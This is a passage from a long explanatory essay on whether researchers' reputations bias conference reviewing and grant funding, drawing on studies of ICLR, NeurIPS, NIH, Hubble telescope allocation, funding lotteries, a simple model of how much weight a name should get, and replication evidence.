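| Acceptance rate, ignoring scores | 1.7 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| Acceptance rate at equal scores | 0.5 points lower | 1.6 points lower |

After correction for multiple tests, the gaps in acceptance remained statistically significant, but the gaps in reviewer scores did not. The researchers conclude that the disparity arises in the decision and not in the reviews. At equal scores, authors outside the top institutions would lose between one acceptance in every 200 borderline papers and one in every 60. The raw difference in acceptance rates can be much larger in a single year. In 2021, area chairs accepted 55.7 percent of borderline papers with a top-25 author and 45.2 percent of those without one.

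The small gap in reviewer scores is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers selected papers with similar scores, so they could not have found a large gap. Acceptance rates also rise so steeply within that range of scores that 0.02 standard deviations corresponds to roughly 1.5 percentage points, about the difference between the last two rows of the table. The study leaves open whether reviewers favour prestigious institutions across all submissions.

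A stricter test also weakens the case for a gap at equal scores. The researchers shuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year 9,999 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. For 2021 to 2025 combined, 27 percent of the shuffles did.

The gap did pass this test at ICLR 2026, which the researchers had reserved for a replication before collecting any of its data. Among 5,486 borderline papers, those without a top-25 author had an acceptance rate 2.8 percentage points lower than those with one, at equal scores. Chance produced a gap that large only 3.3 percent of the time.

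Unfortunately, 2026 was an unusual year for a replication. ICLR disclosed that in November 2025 somebody exploited a bug in the conference's reviewing software and circulated the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 papers, about 45 percent of the total. The organisers gave every paper a new area chair and restored the scores from before the discussion. Some area chairs may therefore have seen names, and all of them had to judge the discussion without the updated scores that usually reflect it. Either problem could have widened the gap at equal scores.

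Within the top 25, the most famous institutions did not benefit most, as we would expect if area chairs were responding to famous names. Compared with papers from outside the top 25, papers with an author at a top-10 institution had an advantage of only 0.5 points, while those whose best-ranked author was at an institution ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points. The researchers added this comparison after the fact, so the pattern may be noise.

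### Are area chairs seeing quality that the scores miss?

As at the web search conference, scores are an imperfect measure of quality, so area chairs may be noticing real strengths that are more common at top institutions.

The researchers tried to check this by following papers after the decision. If area chairs demanded more from authors at less prestigious institutions, those authors' accepted papers should later do better than other accepted papers with the same scores, because they had to meet a higher standard. Their rejected papers should also do better than other rejected papers.

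The team ran 27 such tests, covering institution, country and gender, using outcomes that included citations, novelty and whether rejected papers were later published. It found no convincing evidence of a higher bar. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those from outside the top 25 drew fewer citations than equally scored papers from inside it.

Citations are a poor way to settle this dispute, though, because the Matthew effect gives papers from famous universities extra citations, which could hide a higher bar for papers from other universities. The researchers adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, but that may not remove the whole advantage. They don't claim that the result clears area chairs of bias. Area chairs could still be practising statistical discrimination, which these tests would not detect if the chairs' beliefs about institutions were accurate.

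### How a preprint reveals the authors

Double-blind review hides names only inside the conference's software. ICLR's rules for 2027 allow authors to post a nearly identical paper on arXiv under their names, as long as the submission doesn't refer to it. ICLR's 2026 guide only recommends that reviewers ignore such a version if they see it. Anyone who searches for the title can find the authors in seconds.

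Many reviewers deliberately search for the papers they are reviewing. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) ran an anonymous survey of reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 36 percent of the 753 respondents said they had done this, as did 42 percent of the 97 respondents at a smaller conference on economics and computation. The true share is uncertain because only 16 percent of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to reply.

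Other reviewers come across a paper without looking for it. More than a third of ICML's submissions were already on arXiv by the end of the review process. Rastogi and colleagues asked reviewers whether they had seen these papers outside the review process. They had seen 10.9 percent of those from the ten top-ranked institutions, compared with 7.2 percent of the rest. Authors at higher-ranked institutions were also somewhat more likely to post early. A preprint may be an unknown author's only way to get readers, but reviewers who see it also learn that the author is unknown.

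In *Bias at the Borderline*, the gap at equal scores was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint online before the decision and 0.2 points among papers without one. This is what one would expect if names influenced area chairs. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because the comparison was not one of their main planned tests. Authors choose whether to post preprints, and those who do may differ in confidence, seniority or topic. The area chair also may not have seen the preprint.

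In Rastogi's data from ICML, the correlation between an institution's rank and acceptance was 0.11 for papers that were online and 0.16 for those that were not. If preprints let gatekeepers favour prestigious authors, we would expect the opposite. These figures cover all submissions and don't control for reviewer scores, so they don't refute the ICLR finding, but they are a good reason to consider the question unsettled. A conference could learn more by requiring a random group of authors to keep their preprints anonymous until the decision.

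### Why area chairs have so much room to choose

NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as programme chairs, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

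| Outcome | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted it | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted it | 101 | 580 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 26 percent of the papers in 2014 and 23 percent in 2021. Much of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rates, would have disagreed on about 38 percent of all papers in 2014 and 35 percent in 2021.

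Cortes and Lawrence explain the noise with a simple model of a reviewer's score:

score = *f* + *b* + *e*,

where *f* is the part of the judgement of a paper that reviewers share, *b* is how generous this reviewer is in general, and *e* is this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

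Averaging three reviews reduces the variance due to opinion to 1.27/3, or about 0.42, but that is not enough. It still leaves a standard deviation of 0.65 points, while the averages have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across papers. If ICLR's scores are similarly noisy, ordinary luck in the choice of reviewers moves a paper's average by half the standard deviation across papers, which is the distance from the middle of the borderline band to its edge.

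After the 2021 experiment, the organisers asked area chairs and senior area chairs about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48 percent of the answers, the chairs said the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45 percent and preferred the other committee's in only 7 percent.

Unlike prestige bias, noise can help or hurt any author. For a single author, the choice of reviewers probably matters far more than a gap of one or two percentage points. But when the scores don't show which of two papers is better, the area chair has to rely on something else, and even a slight preference for a familiar name can decide the outcome.

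Greater selectivity makes the disagreement worse. When the 2021 committees chose papers for talks and other special recognition, one picked 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on only three. More agreement would not necessarily be an improvement, since two committees that both favoured famous authors would agree more often.

### What blinding protects

Blinding protects against prestige bias most when reviewers first read and score a paper they have never seen. It protects less when an area chair decides a close case and can find the authors' names with a quick search. It offers no protection before submission, a stage where ICLR has now added a rule based on track record.

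For 2027, ICLR allows each author to submit only one paper where nobody on the author list has previously published at a major AI venue. ICLR explains that about 20 percent of submissions in 2026 had no author on the programme committee. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The organisers say they want to save reviewers' time, not judge people by their credentials, and a newcomer's one paper still gets double-blind review.

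The rule could still affect alignment researchers whose earlier work appeared only on forums. A newcomer with two good papers can submit both by finding a co-author who has published at one of the listed venues. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that this may tempt established researchers to put their names on work they did not do.

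## Does past success win the next grant, and do blind review or lotteries change that?

A conference reviews finished work, so it can hide the author's name and still show reviewers everything they are supposed to judge. A funder pays for work that hasn't been done yet, and the same plan for a difficult experiment is worth more from someone who can carry it out. Funders therefore ask about an applicant's skills, equipment and earlier results, and many also look at the applicant's past grants.

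An earlier grant shows that a panel once preferred this applicant to others, but the panel may have been choosing between near-equals, and the winner then had money that the loser lacked. If the next funder treats the win as proof of ability, one close decision can affect a whole career. This is Merton's Matthew effect applied to grants, and it is hard to test because able people also keep winning on merit.

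### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, separated the effect of winning from the effect of ability. They studied a €250,000 grant that the Dutch national research council awards to recent PhDs. Their method, a regression discontinuity design, works like this:

1. A committee scores the applications and ranks them.
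2. The council funds everyone above a certain rank and nobody below it.
3. Scores are noisy, so it is close to chance whether an applicant near the line lands just above it or just below. The two lowest-ranked winners and the two highest-ranked losers should be about equally able.
4. The researchers follow both groups for years. If only ability mattered, later success would rise gradually with rank. A sudden jump at the funding line, and nowhere else, is the effect of winning.

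They found such a jump.

| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After four years, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more on average than the narrow losers from major Dutch and European competitions, and after eight years about €180,000 more. Excluding the first grant, the winners' eight-year total was more than twice the losers'. Applicants at other neighbouring ranks did not differ significantly in later funding, which is good evidence that winning the first grant caused the gap.

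Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. The percentages in the table allow a rough estimate of how much. Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, narrow winners succeeded about 44 percent of the time (26 out of 59) and narrow losers 25 percent of the time (10 out of 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won, closing roughly 30 percent of the gap. If the missing applications had succeeded at the winners' rate instead, about half the gap would have closed. Both estimates assume that those who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did, which may be too generous. Bol and colleagues found that losers leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain the difference.

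The rest of the gap comes from winners doing better when they did apply. A stronger publication record doesn't seem to be the reason, because publication and citation counts showed no jump at the line after the grant, just as they had shown none before it. The grant itself may have impressed later reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to prepare a better proposal. The design cannot separate these explanations. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in Britain. Winning an early grant led to more research income later but, across the whole sample, no other difference in academic output. Women who won did increase their citations and influence compared with women who did not.

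The Dutch figures are probably not typical. In other countries, the advantage of a narrow win appears to be much smaller and seems to come mainly from winners applying more often, with little sign that reviewers score them more generously. Hiding past grants from reviewers does not help applicants who never apply again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to the funding cutoff, which costs almost nothing and might persuade near-winners to try again.

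### What an honour does for papers already written

A grant brings both money and prestige. To isolate the effect of prestige, *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) examines papers that scientists had published before receiving an honour, since nothing that came with the honour could have improved those papers.

The honour was an appointment as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives selected American biomedical scientists large research budgets. The team paired each appointee's paper with one by someone who had won a prize early in their career but had not been appointed. The two papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had a similar number of authors, and had nearly the same citation rate until the appointment. If researchers then cited the appointee's paper more than its match, their opinion of the author had presumably changed.

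Overall, the appointment barely raised citations to earlier papers. Citations rose slightly in the first year after it and then drifted back. Most papers two or more years old gained little or nothing. The exception was papers published the year before the appointment, which gained an average of 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while the comparison papers averaged 68 in total. That gain would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile, but it is proportionally about half the size of the difference between Lewontin and Hubby's twin papers.

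Even this estimate may be too high. A paper less than a year old has hardly any citation history, so the matching is weakest for the papers that show the effect. The institute's selectors may have recognised that some of these papers were important before their citation counts reflected it.

The boost also depended on how hard the paper was to judge. It was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and larger for papers that covered new topics or drew on distant fields. Scientists who were less established when the institute appointed them gained more than already eminent ones. Readers seem to rely on an author's standing mostly when they have little other evidence of a paper's quality, which is often the case in alignment research.

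Azoulay and colleagues also show that a study can easily exaggerate the Matthew effect. When they compared papers written after the appointment and matched only the scientists, the appointees had a much clearer advantage. Requiring the paired papers to come from the same journal removed more than a third of that advantage. Many older studies of prestige did not make this correction.

### Blacking out names at the NIH

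The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has tested whether hiding applicants' identities changes how reviewers score grant proposals. It ran the test because Black scientists were 55 percent as likely as White scientists to win NIH research funding between 2000 and 2006. The results are also useful evidence on reputation, because their most plausible explanations involve the standing of applicants and their institutions.

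*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 applications that the NIH had already reviewed. Black scientists had written 400 of them. Another 400 were by White scientists and matched the first group on earlier scores, field, career stage and several other features. The last 400 were a random selection of White scientists' applications. Staff removed names, institutions and other identifying details from a copy of each application. Three new reviewers scored the original and three others scored the redacted copy, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

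| Applications from | Original | Redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black scientists | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse |
| White scientists, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White scientists, random | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

Redaction roughly halved the racial gap, but only by lowering the scores of White applicants. Hiding names had a similarly one-sided effect in the ecology trial.

The statistical support is mixed. The team's one preregistered main test, of whether redaction affected the Black and matched White applications differently, was not significant (*p* = 0.17). A second test, using the random White sample, was significant but not preregistered. Nakamura and colleagues suggest paying more attention to the similar pattern in both comparisons than to the difference in significance. The similarity is informative, but both comparisons use the same 400 applications from Black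 scientists, so they aren't independent.

There are two main explanations for the lower scores. Reviewers may have been favoring well-known applicants and institutions because of their reputations, and redaction removed that advantage. Or redaction may have weakened the applications, because applicants wrote them expecting reviewers to know who they were. A leading expert in some technique, for example, might reasonably have left out details that reviewers could infer from the expert's name. In that case, the effect would fade once applicants learned to write for blinded reviewers.

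Reviewers also guessed what kind of institution each application came from. They gave scores about 0.45 points worse to applications they attributed to institutions with little NIH funding, after adjusting for the institution's actual funding and other features. Prestige bias could explain this, but reviewers guessed after scoring, so a weak application may instead have led them to guess that the institution had little funding.

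Reviewers of redacted applications correctly named the applicant or research group in 22 percent of cases, although excluding those cases barely changed the main result. About 28 percent of these reviewers did not believe that anonymous applications allowed a fair, thorough and competent review. Redacting one application took two to eight hours and checking it took another two to four, so the experiment needed between 4,800 and 14,400 hours of staff time. The NIH could not redact every application this way. Asking applicants to leave out their own names would take much less staff time.

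### Anonymous proposals for the Hubble telescope

Astronomers applying to use the Hubble Space Telescope have had to anonymize their proposals since 2018. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates observing time, became concerned when it found that between 2001 and 2012, 23 percent of proposals led by men had succeeded, compared with 19 percent of those led by women. Before requiring anonymity, it tried making the lead scientist's name less prominent, but this had no effect.

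In 2017 the institute invited two outside researchers to watch its panels. Reid recounts in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that the researchers saw no gender gap in the grades reviewers gave before meeting. The gap appeared after the panels talked, and almost half of the discussions turned to the people behind the proposal. The disparities at ICLR also seem to arise after the first scores, when people have to make a decision.

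*Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) describes the system the institute adopted. Applicants write about their earlier work without revealing that it is theirs. An observer called a leveler sits in on each panel and interrupts if discussion turns from the science to the scientists. After ranking the proposals, the panel can read a separate account of each team's expertise and disqualify a team that could not do the work. It cannot replace a disqualified proposal with another, so this step is of little use for rescuing a low-ranked proposal from a team the panel favours.

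In the first round, 12 of the 138 proposals led by women succeeded (8.7 percent), compared with 28 of the 351 led by men (8.0 percent). It was the first time women had the higher success rate since the institute began keeping track, but moving one award from a woman to a man would have reversed the order. Reid said it was too early to draw broad conclusions.

Results from three rounds are more persuasive. Berkowitz (2021), in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, reports that the gender gap shrank from about five percentage points to one. The share of successful proposals led by people who had never won Hubble time rose from around 5 percent to 30 percent. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) puts the remaining gender difference at 9.3 percent. If that is a relative difference, it is about two percentage points at a success rate of one in five.

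The large rise in first-time winners is the result most relevant to reputation, but some of it may reflect changes in who applied. When the institute asked astronomers about the plan, their answers suggested that anonymity would encourage junior scientists to lead proposals. Experienced teams may also be more willing to name a junior member as leader when the leader's name no longer helps the proposal.

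Other observatories and funders have had varied results:

- In a NASA programme for analysing astrophysics data, women led 26 percent of proposals before the change but only 16 percent of those in the top two places of their panel's ranking. Afterwards the figures were 31 and 32 percent, according to Berkowitz.
- The ALMA radio observatory in Chile adopted anonymous proposals in 2021 along with a system in which applicants review one another. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) finds no statistically significant change in how men's and women's proposals ranked, though a modest change could have escaped detection.
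- The Beckman Foundation, which funds young American scientists, began hiding names and institutions in the first stage of its competition in 2020. The share of awards going to applicants from 25 top institutions fell from 75 percent to 45 percent.

The Beckman result is the most relevant to institutional prestige. It suggests that a blind first stage can affect final awards even if reviewers see the names later. But like the Hubble and NASA results, it compares different years, so changes in the applicants or reviewers could explain some of the drop.

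Astronomers worried that a blinded panel would approve proposals from people who couldn't carry them out. In the first blinded Hubble round, most panels were so confident in their choices that they declined to look at the teams, and nobody raised concerns about the expertise of any highly ranked team. This is reassuring about telescope time but weaker evidence about grants, because Hubble's own staff operate the telescope, while a funder who pays a researcher's salary for two years depends heavily on how that person responds when the plan goes wrong. Berkowitz also notes that only the teams' later publications can show whether they delivered what they promised.

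### The NIH's lighter rule

The NIH cannot leave the applicant out of its decisions entirely because federal regulations require reviewers to evaluate the investigator and the research environment, according to the University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework*. A two-stage process like Hubble's might still satisfy those regulations, but the NIH chose a smaller change.

Until January 2025, NIH reviewers gave five scores from 1 to 9, including one for the investigators and one for their environment. Under the *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they now score only the importance of the research and the rigour and feasibility of the plan. They judge whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient for this project and, if not, explain what is missing. NIH hopes this will stop general scientific reputation from having too much influence.

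Reviewers still see the names, though, and consider expertise in the overall score, which matters most. A famous name may also influence their view of the plan, as Smith's name influenced reviewers' views of the manuscript in the Nobel experiment.

NIH panels have used the Simplified Review Framework since summer 2025. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) presents the impressions of panel chairs, which cannot show whether the awards have changed. The most recent attempt to predict the effect is *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026). It uses scores from 2014 to 2016, when panels discussed 56 percent of proposals from White scientists and 44 percent of those from Black scientists. Proposals that a panel does not discuss drop out of the competition, so this difference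 accounts for a large part of the funding gap.

Prakash and colleagues converted the old nine-point ratings of investigators and environments into pass or fail. Nobody knows exactly how reviewers combine their ratings into an overall score, so the team tried two extreme assumptions. If reviewers set the pass mark in line with how many proposals panels had historically discussed, neither assumption changed the racial gap much. But removing the gap in reviewers' preliminary overall scores could eliminate the racial gap. This is a thought experiment about race, and reviewers may behave differently with the new form. Still, it gives little reason to expect that changing how reviewers rate the applicant will do much if the overall score is still left to their discretion.

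Under the framework, reviewers can no longer record separately that a team is exceptional rather than merely competent. They can still reward an exceptional team in the overall score, so the NIH probably loses little information and removes little bias.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, the funder screens proposals for quality and draws lots among those it cannot reliably rank. Reviewers can still consider an applicant's ability when screening, but they cannot use the applicant's reputation to break a tie.

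Lottery schemes differ in how much they leave to chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. A panel judges which proposals are viable and could transform their field, and all of those enter the draw. The British Academy has used a similar approach since 2022 for small grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences.

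The Swiss National Science Foundation reserves its lottery for close cases. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. A statistical model adjusts for how strict each assessor is and estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. The foundation can fund proposals whose whole range is above the funding line, reject those whose whole range is below it, and enter the rest in a lottery for the remaining money.

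A partial lottery removes reputation bias only from the final choice, so it works better after a blind first stage. In an invented example, a funder has 100 proposals and 20 grants. It funds the best 10, rejects the bottom 60 and draws lots among the other 30 for the last 10 grants. If well-known applicants wrote 15 of those 30 proposals, a panel that broke ties by reputation might give them all 10 grants, while a draw would give them 5 on average. But if prestige had already lifted some of their weaker proposals into the draw, so that they held 20 of the 30 places, they could expect 6 or 7. They would also keep any advantage they had among the best 10.

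A lottery also discards whatever information the scores still contain. If a proposal just above the middle of the pool is slightly better than one just below, the lottery still gives both the same chance. The funder loses little if the scores in this range are mostly noise, and more if they predict results. The Swiss method limits this loss by keeping the pool narrow, but it also lets reviewers who know the applicants decide more of the outcome.

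*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), by Liu, Choy and colleagues, surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants, which use a lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 63 percent thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25 percent did not. Only 40 percent supported using one for other kinds of grant, and 37 percent were against it. Winners were more favourable than losers, and fewer than half of those invited replied, so applicants as a whole may be more sceptical. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application, which weakens the common argument that lotteries save researchers time.

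In Britain, the academy reported after the early rounds that its grants were reaching a more diverse group of researchers and institutions. The draw may have done this by removing bias, or the publicity may have attracted people who would not otherwise have applied. Much of the Dutch gap came from people who stopped applying, so a lottery that persuades more of them to apply could be useful even if reviewers' preferences don't change.

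A lottery could also weaken the Matthew effect after the award. Somebody who loses a lottery has less reason to conclude that their work is poor, and a later funder that knows chance decided the result has no reason to prefer the winner. But if the winner's CV lists the grant without mentioning the lottery, the next panel may still treat it as an honour. Funders could test whether a lottery weakens the effect by following the winners and losers of each draw. Because the two groups differ only by chance, this test wouldn't need the Dutch study's assumption that people on either side of a funding line are equally able.

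## How much does a researcher's reputation say about whether the work is sound?

Choosing among close proposals by lottery and hiding names from reviewers both ignore reputation, which is wasteful if reputation predicts which projects will turn out well. Reviews are noisy, so a gatekeeper with only one review of a paper has good reason to also consider whether the author's last ten papers held up. A simple model shows how much weight that record should get, but it is harder to find out whether real reputations deserve that weight.

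### The weight a name should get

Suppose a gatekeeper wants to estimate the quality of a paper. The author's reputation suggests an average quality *m*, and papers by authors with that reputation vary around the average with variance *v*. A reviewer reads the paper and gives it a score *s*, which is the true quality plus random error with variance *n*. If quality and error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best estimate is

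(*n*·*m* + *v*·*s*) / (*n* + *v*).

The estimate of a paper's soundness is a weighted average of the author's reputation and the review. Reputation gets more weight when reviews are noisier, and less when the author's papers vary more in quality.

For example, let *v* = 1, and let *m* be 0.5 for a known author and 0 for an unknown one. The last column gives the known author's advantage when both papers receive the same score.

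| Noise in the review (*n*) | Weight on the review | Weight on the reputation | What the name adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The middle row is realistic for a single conference reviewer, since personal opinion accounted for about half the variance in NeurIPS scores. The name adds less when there are more reviews. Averaging four independent reviews with *n* = 1 lowers the noise variance to 0.25, so the name adds 0.1.

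Reputation can affect decisions even if well-known authors are no better on average than others. Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, models an editor who knows how good some authors' papers usually are but knows nothing about the other authors. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* gives a numerical version. Authors' average quality varies around 0 with variance 1, each author's papers vary around that author's average with variance 1, and review noise has variance 1. The editor accepts any paper with an estimated quality above 2.

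This editor accepts 5.1 percent of papers by familiar authors and 4.2 percent of papers by unfamiliar ones, although the two groups are equally good. Suppose an author's papers average 2 and a new one scores 2.5. If the editor knows the author, they estimate the paper's quality at 2.25 and accept it. If not, they have to pull the score towards the average of the whole field, and the resulting estimate of 1.67 is too low for acceptance.

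The journal ends up with better papers this way, but Heesen argues that it wrongs good authors the editor doesn't know, and recommends hiding names from editors too. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* instead proposes getting more reviews for unfamiliar authors. In its example, two reviews for an unfamiliar author and one for a familiar author make the acceptance rates equal, and the editor doesn't have to ignore anything. The proposal assumes editors' impressions of authors are unbiased, and the paper concedes that few real editors come close to this.

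### Counting a reputation twice

The formula is only right if the gatekeeper uses the reputation once. Suppose the reviewer knows who the author is, combines the name with the evidence in the paper, and reports the resulting estimate as a score. With *v* = 1 and *n* = 1, that estimate is (*m* + *s*)/2. If the editor mistakes it for a raw score and applies the formula again, the result is

(*m* + (*m* + *s*)/2) / 2 = 0.75*m* + 0.25*s*.

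The name now adds 0.375 instead of 0.25, and the weight on the evidence has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. If both authors' papers deserve a raw score of 1, the correct estimates are 0.75 for the known author and 0.5 for the unknown one. Double counting lowers them to 0.625 and 0.25, so an editor who accepts anything above 0.4 wrongly rejects the unknown author's paper.

A longer chain of gatekeepers makes this worse. In the table below, only the first gatekeeper reads the paper, and each later one treats the previous one's estimate as a raw score.

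| Gatekeepers so far | Weight on the evidence | What the name adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

By the fourth gate, the original review has little effect on the final estimate. That estimate is close to what the gatekeepers would have guessed from the name alone, but it looks as if four people agreed on it. Four independent reviews, properly combined, would have reduced the name's contribution to 0.1.

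Earlier decisions can also raise *m* itself. If a famous referee helped somebody win a fellowship, the next funder may count the fellowship and the referee as separate evidence.

An editor who knows that a reviewer has adjusted for the author's name can undo the adjustment, as *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* points out. In this example, the raw score is twice the reported score, minus *m*. But real reviewers rarely know how much a name influenced them, so it would be safer to hide the name from reviewers and let one later decision-maker consider the author's record.

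### Do reviewers notice anything that isn't on the CV?

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether review scores contain information beyond an applicant's record. They followed 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and compared grants that the same panel scored in the same year. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19.6 percent fewer citations to the resulting papers.

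Among applicants with similar publication records, the difference was 15.2 percent, so roughly a fifth of the scores' apparent predictive power came from information anyone could have found in a list of the applicant's publications. When Li and Agha also adjusted for experience, earlier grants, gender, ethnicity and the rank of the applicant's institution, the difference barely changed, to 14.8 percent. Reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals, although they could see the applicants' names and may have known things about them that Li and Agha could not measure.

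Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. If one highly cited grant and one less cited grant were picked at random, the highly cited one would have the better score 54 percent of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

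These results are compatible, because a very large sample can reveal an average difference too small to help anyone choose between two good proposals. Leaving out the weaker scores also makes any correlation look smaller, and Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award. But a funder with little money has to choose among the proposals with stronger scores, so Fang and colleagues' figure is more relevant to close decisions.

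They suggest choosing what to fund from the best 20 percent, either at random or according to the agency's priorities. Under the formula, relying on reputation seems better, because noisy reviews increase the weight on *m*. That would help only if reputation predicts results within the same narrow range, which neither analysis tested directly.

### Do well-regarded authors' results replicate?

Replication means repeating a study to see whether the result recurs. It is a better test of soundness than later productivity, because an author's fame can't produce the effect in another laboratory.

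*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) compared authors' reputations with the estimated replicability of more than 14,000 papers. Papers by authors with more publications and greater citation impact had better estimated chances of replicating, but the prestige of the author's university made no difference. If this is right, gatekeepers should base *m* on the author's own record and ignore the university.

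However, the replication estimates for those 14,000 studies came from a machine learning model that used the text of each paper, not from repeating the studies. The model was trained on just 388 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, whose writers co-wrote a published critique, objects that the 388 papers came from different journals and subfields than most of the 14,000. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data and showed that the predictions also tracked language style.

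The problem with style is especially serious here because experienced authors may write in a way that the model associates with replicable work. Their records would then correlate with high predicted replicability even if their results were no more reliable than anyone else's. The original team responded in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023), but AI Snake Oil maintains that the response did not address the substance of its critique.

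Other attempts at machine prediction have had mixed results. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, correctly predicted about 70 percent of replication outcomes, and did as well on a new set of studies. The three AI systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* could not distinguish replicable claims from non-replicable ones. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public competition in which none of the ten teams in the first round did better than giving every claim a 50 percent chance, but all 15 teams in the second round did. The finding about authors' records is therefore a plausible hypothesis that still needs testing against real replications.

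Such a test is now feasible. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, and somebody could compare the outcomes with the original authors' track records at the time of publication.

Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, studied 100 researchers who had tried to replicate one of five well-known findings. They measured each researcher's standing by *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that the person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A researcher's *h*-index did not predict whether their replication succeeded. This is only indirect evidence about whether eminent researchers' own discoveries are sound. If an original effect doesn't exist, a skilled researcher shouldn't find it either.

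A journal's reputation may not be a much better guide to whether work is sound than a university's. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* reports that the highest-ranking journals did not stand out in replication projects covering several journals. It also notes that these projects were too small to be conclusive, and that image duplication was less common in higher-ranking journals.

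### Why citations are a poor test

Researchers often use citations to measure quality because citations are much easier to collect than replications. Heesen cites studies of economics and accounting journals that found papers by authors connected to the editor were cited more than other papers. Heesen takes this as evidence that editors use their connections to find good work. But authors who know editors are probably also better known to readers, and readers cite well-known authors more.

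Using citations to test whether reputation predicts quality is circular, because reputation itself can raise citations. Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator, for example, raised citations to the previous year's papers by roughly a third, although the papers had not changed. Anyone who used citations to measure quality would conclude that these papers were better than comparable ones. A study could therefore find that reputation predicts citations very well even if it does not predict soundness at all.

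*What do Editors Maximize?*, a study of four leading economics journals, allows for a gap between citations and quality in its model. If a prolific author's paper gets more citations than its referees' reports would predict, the referees may have underrated it, or readers may have cited it because of who wrote it. The citation count alone is not enough to tell which.

Citations also seem to be a weak guide to whether a result is true. *Pandora's Box* describes an analysis of three replication projects, in which studies that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. The difference persisted after the projects published their results. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* also concludes that citations are a poor measure of research quality, using evidence that includes 190 replication attempts.

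Li and Agha's results also depend partly on citations, but they counted patents that cited the funded research as well. A review score one standard deviation worse predicted 14 percent fewer of these patents. Private firms held most of them and presumably care less about a scientist's academic standing, so the patents are better evidence than citations that the reviewers recognised useful work.

### Can a good argument replace trust in its author?

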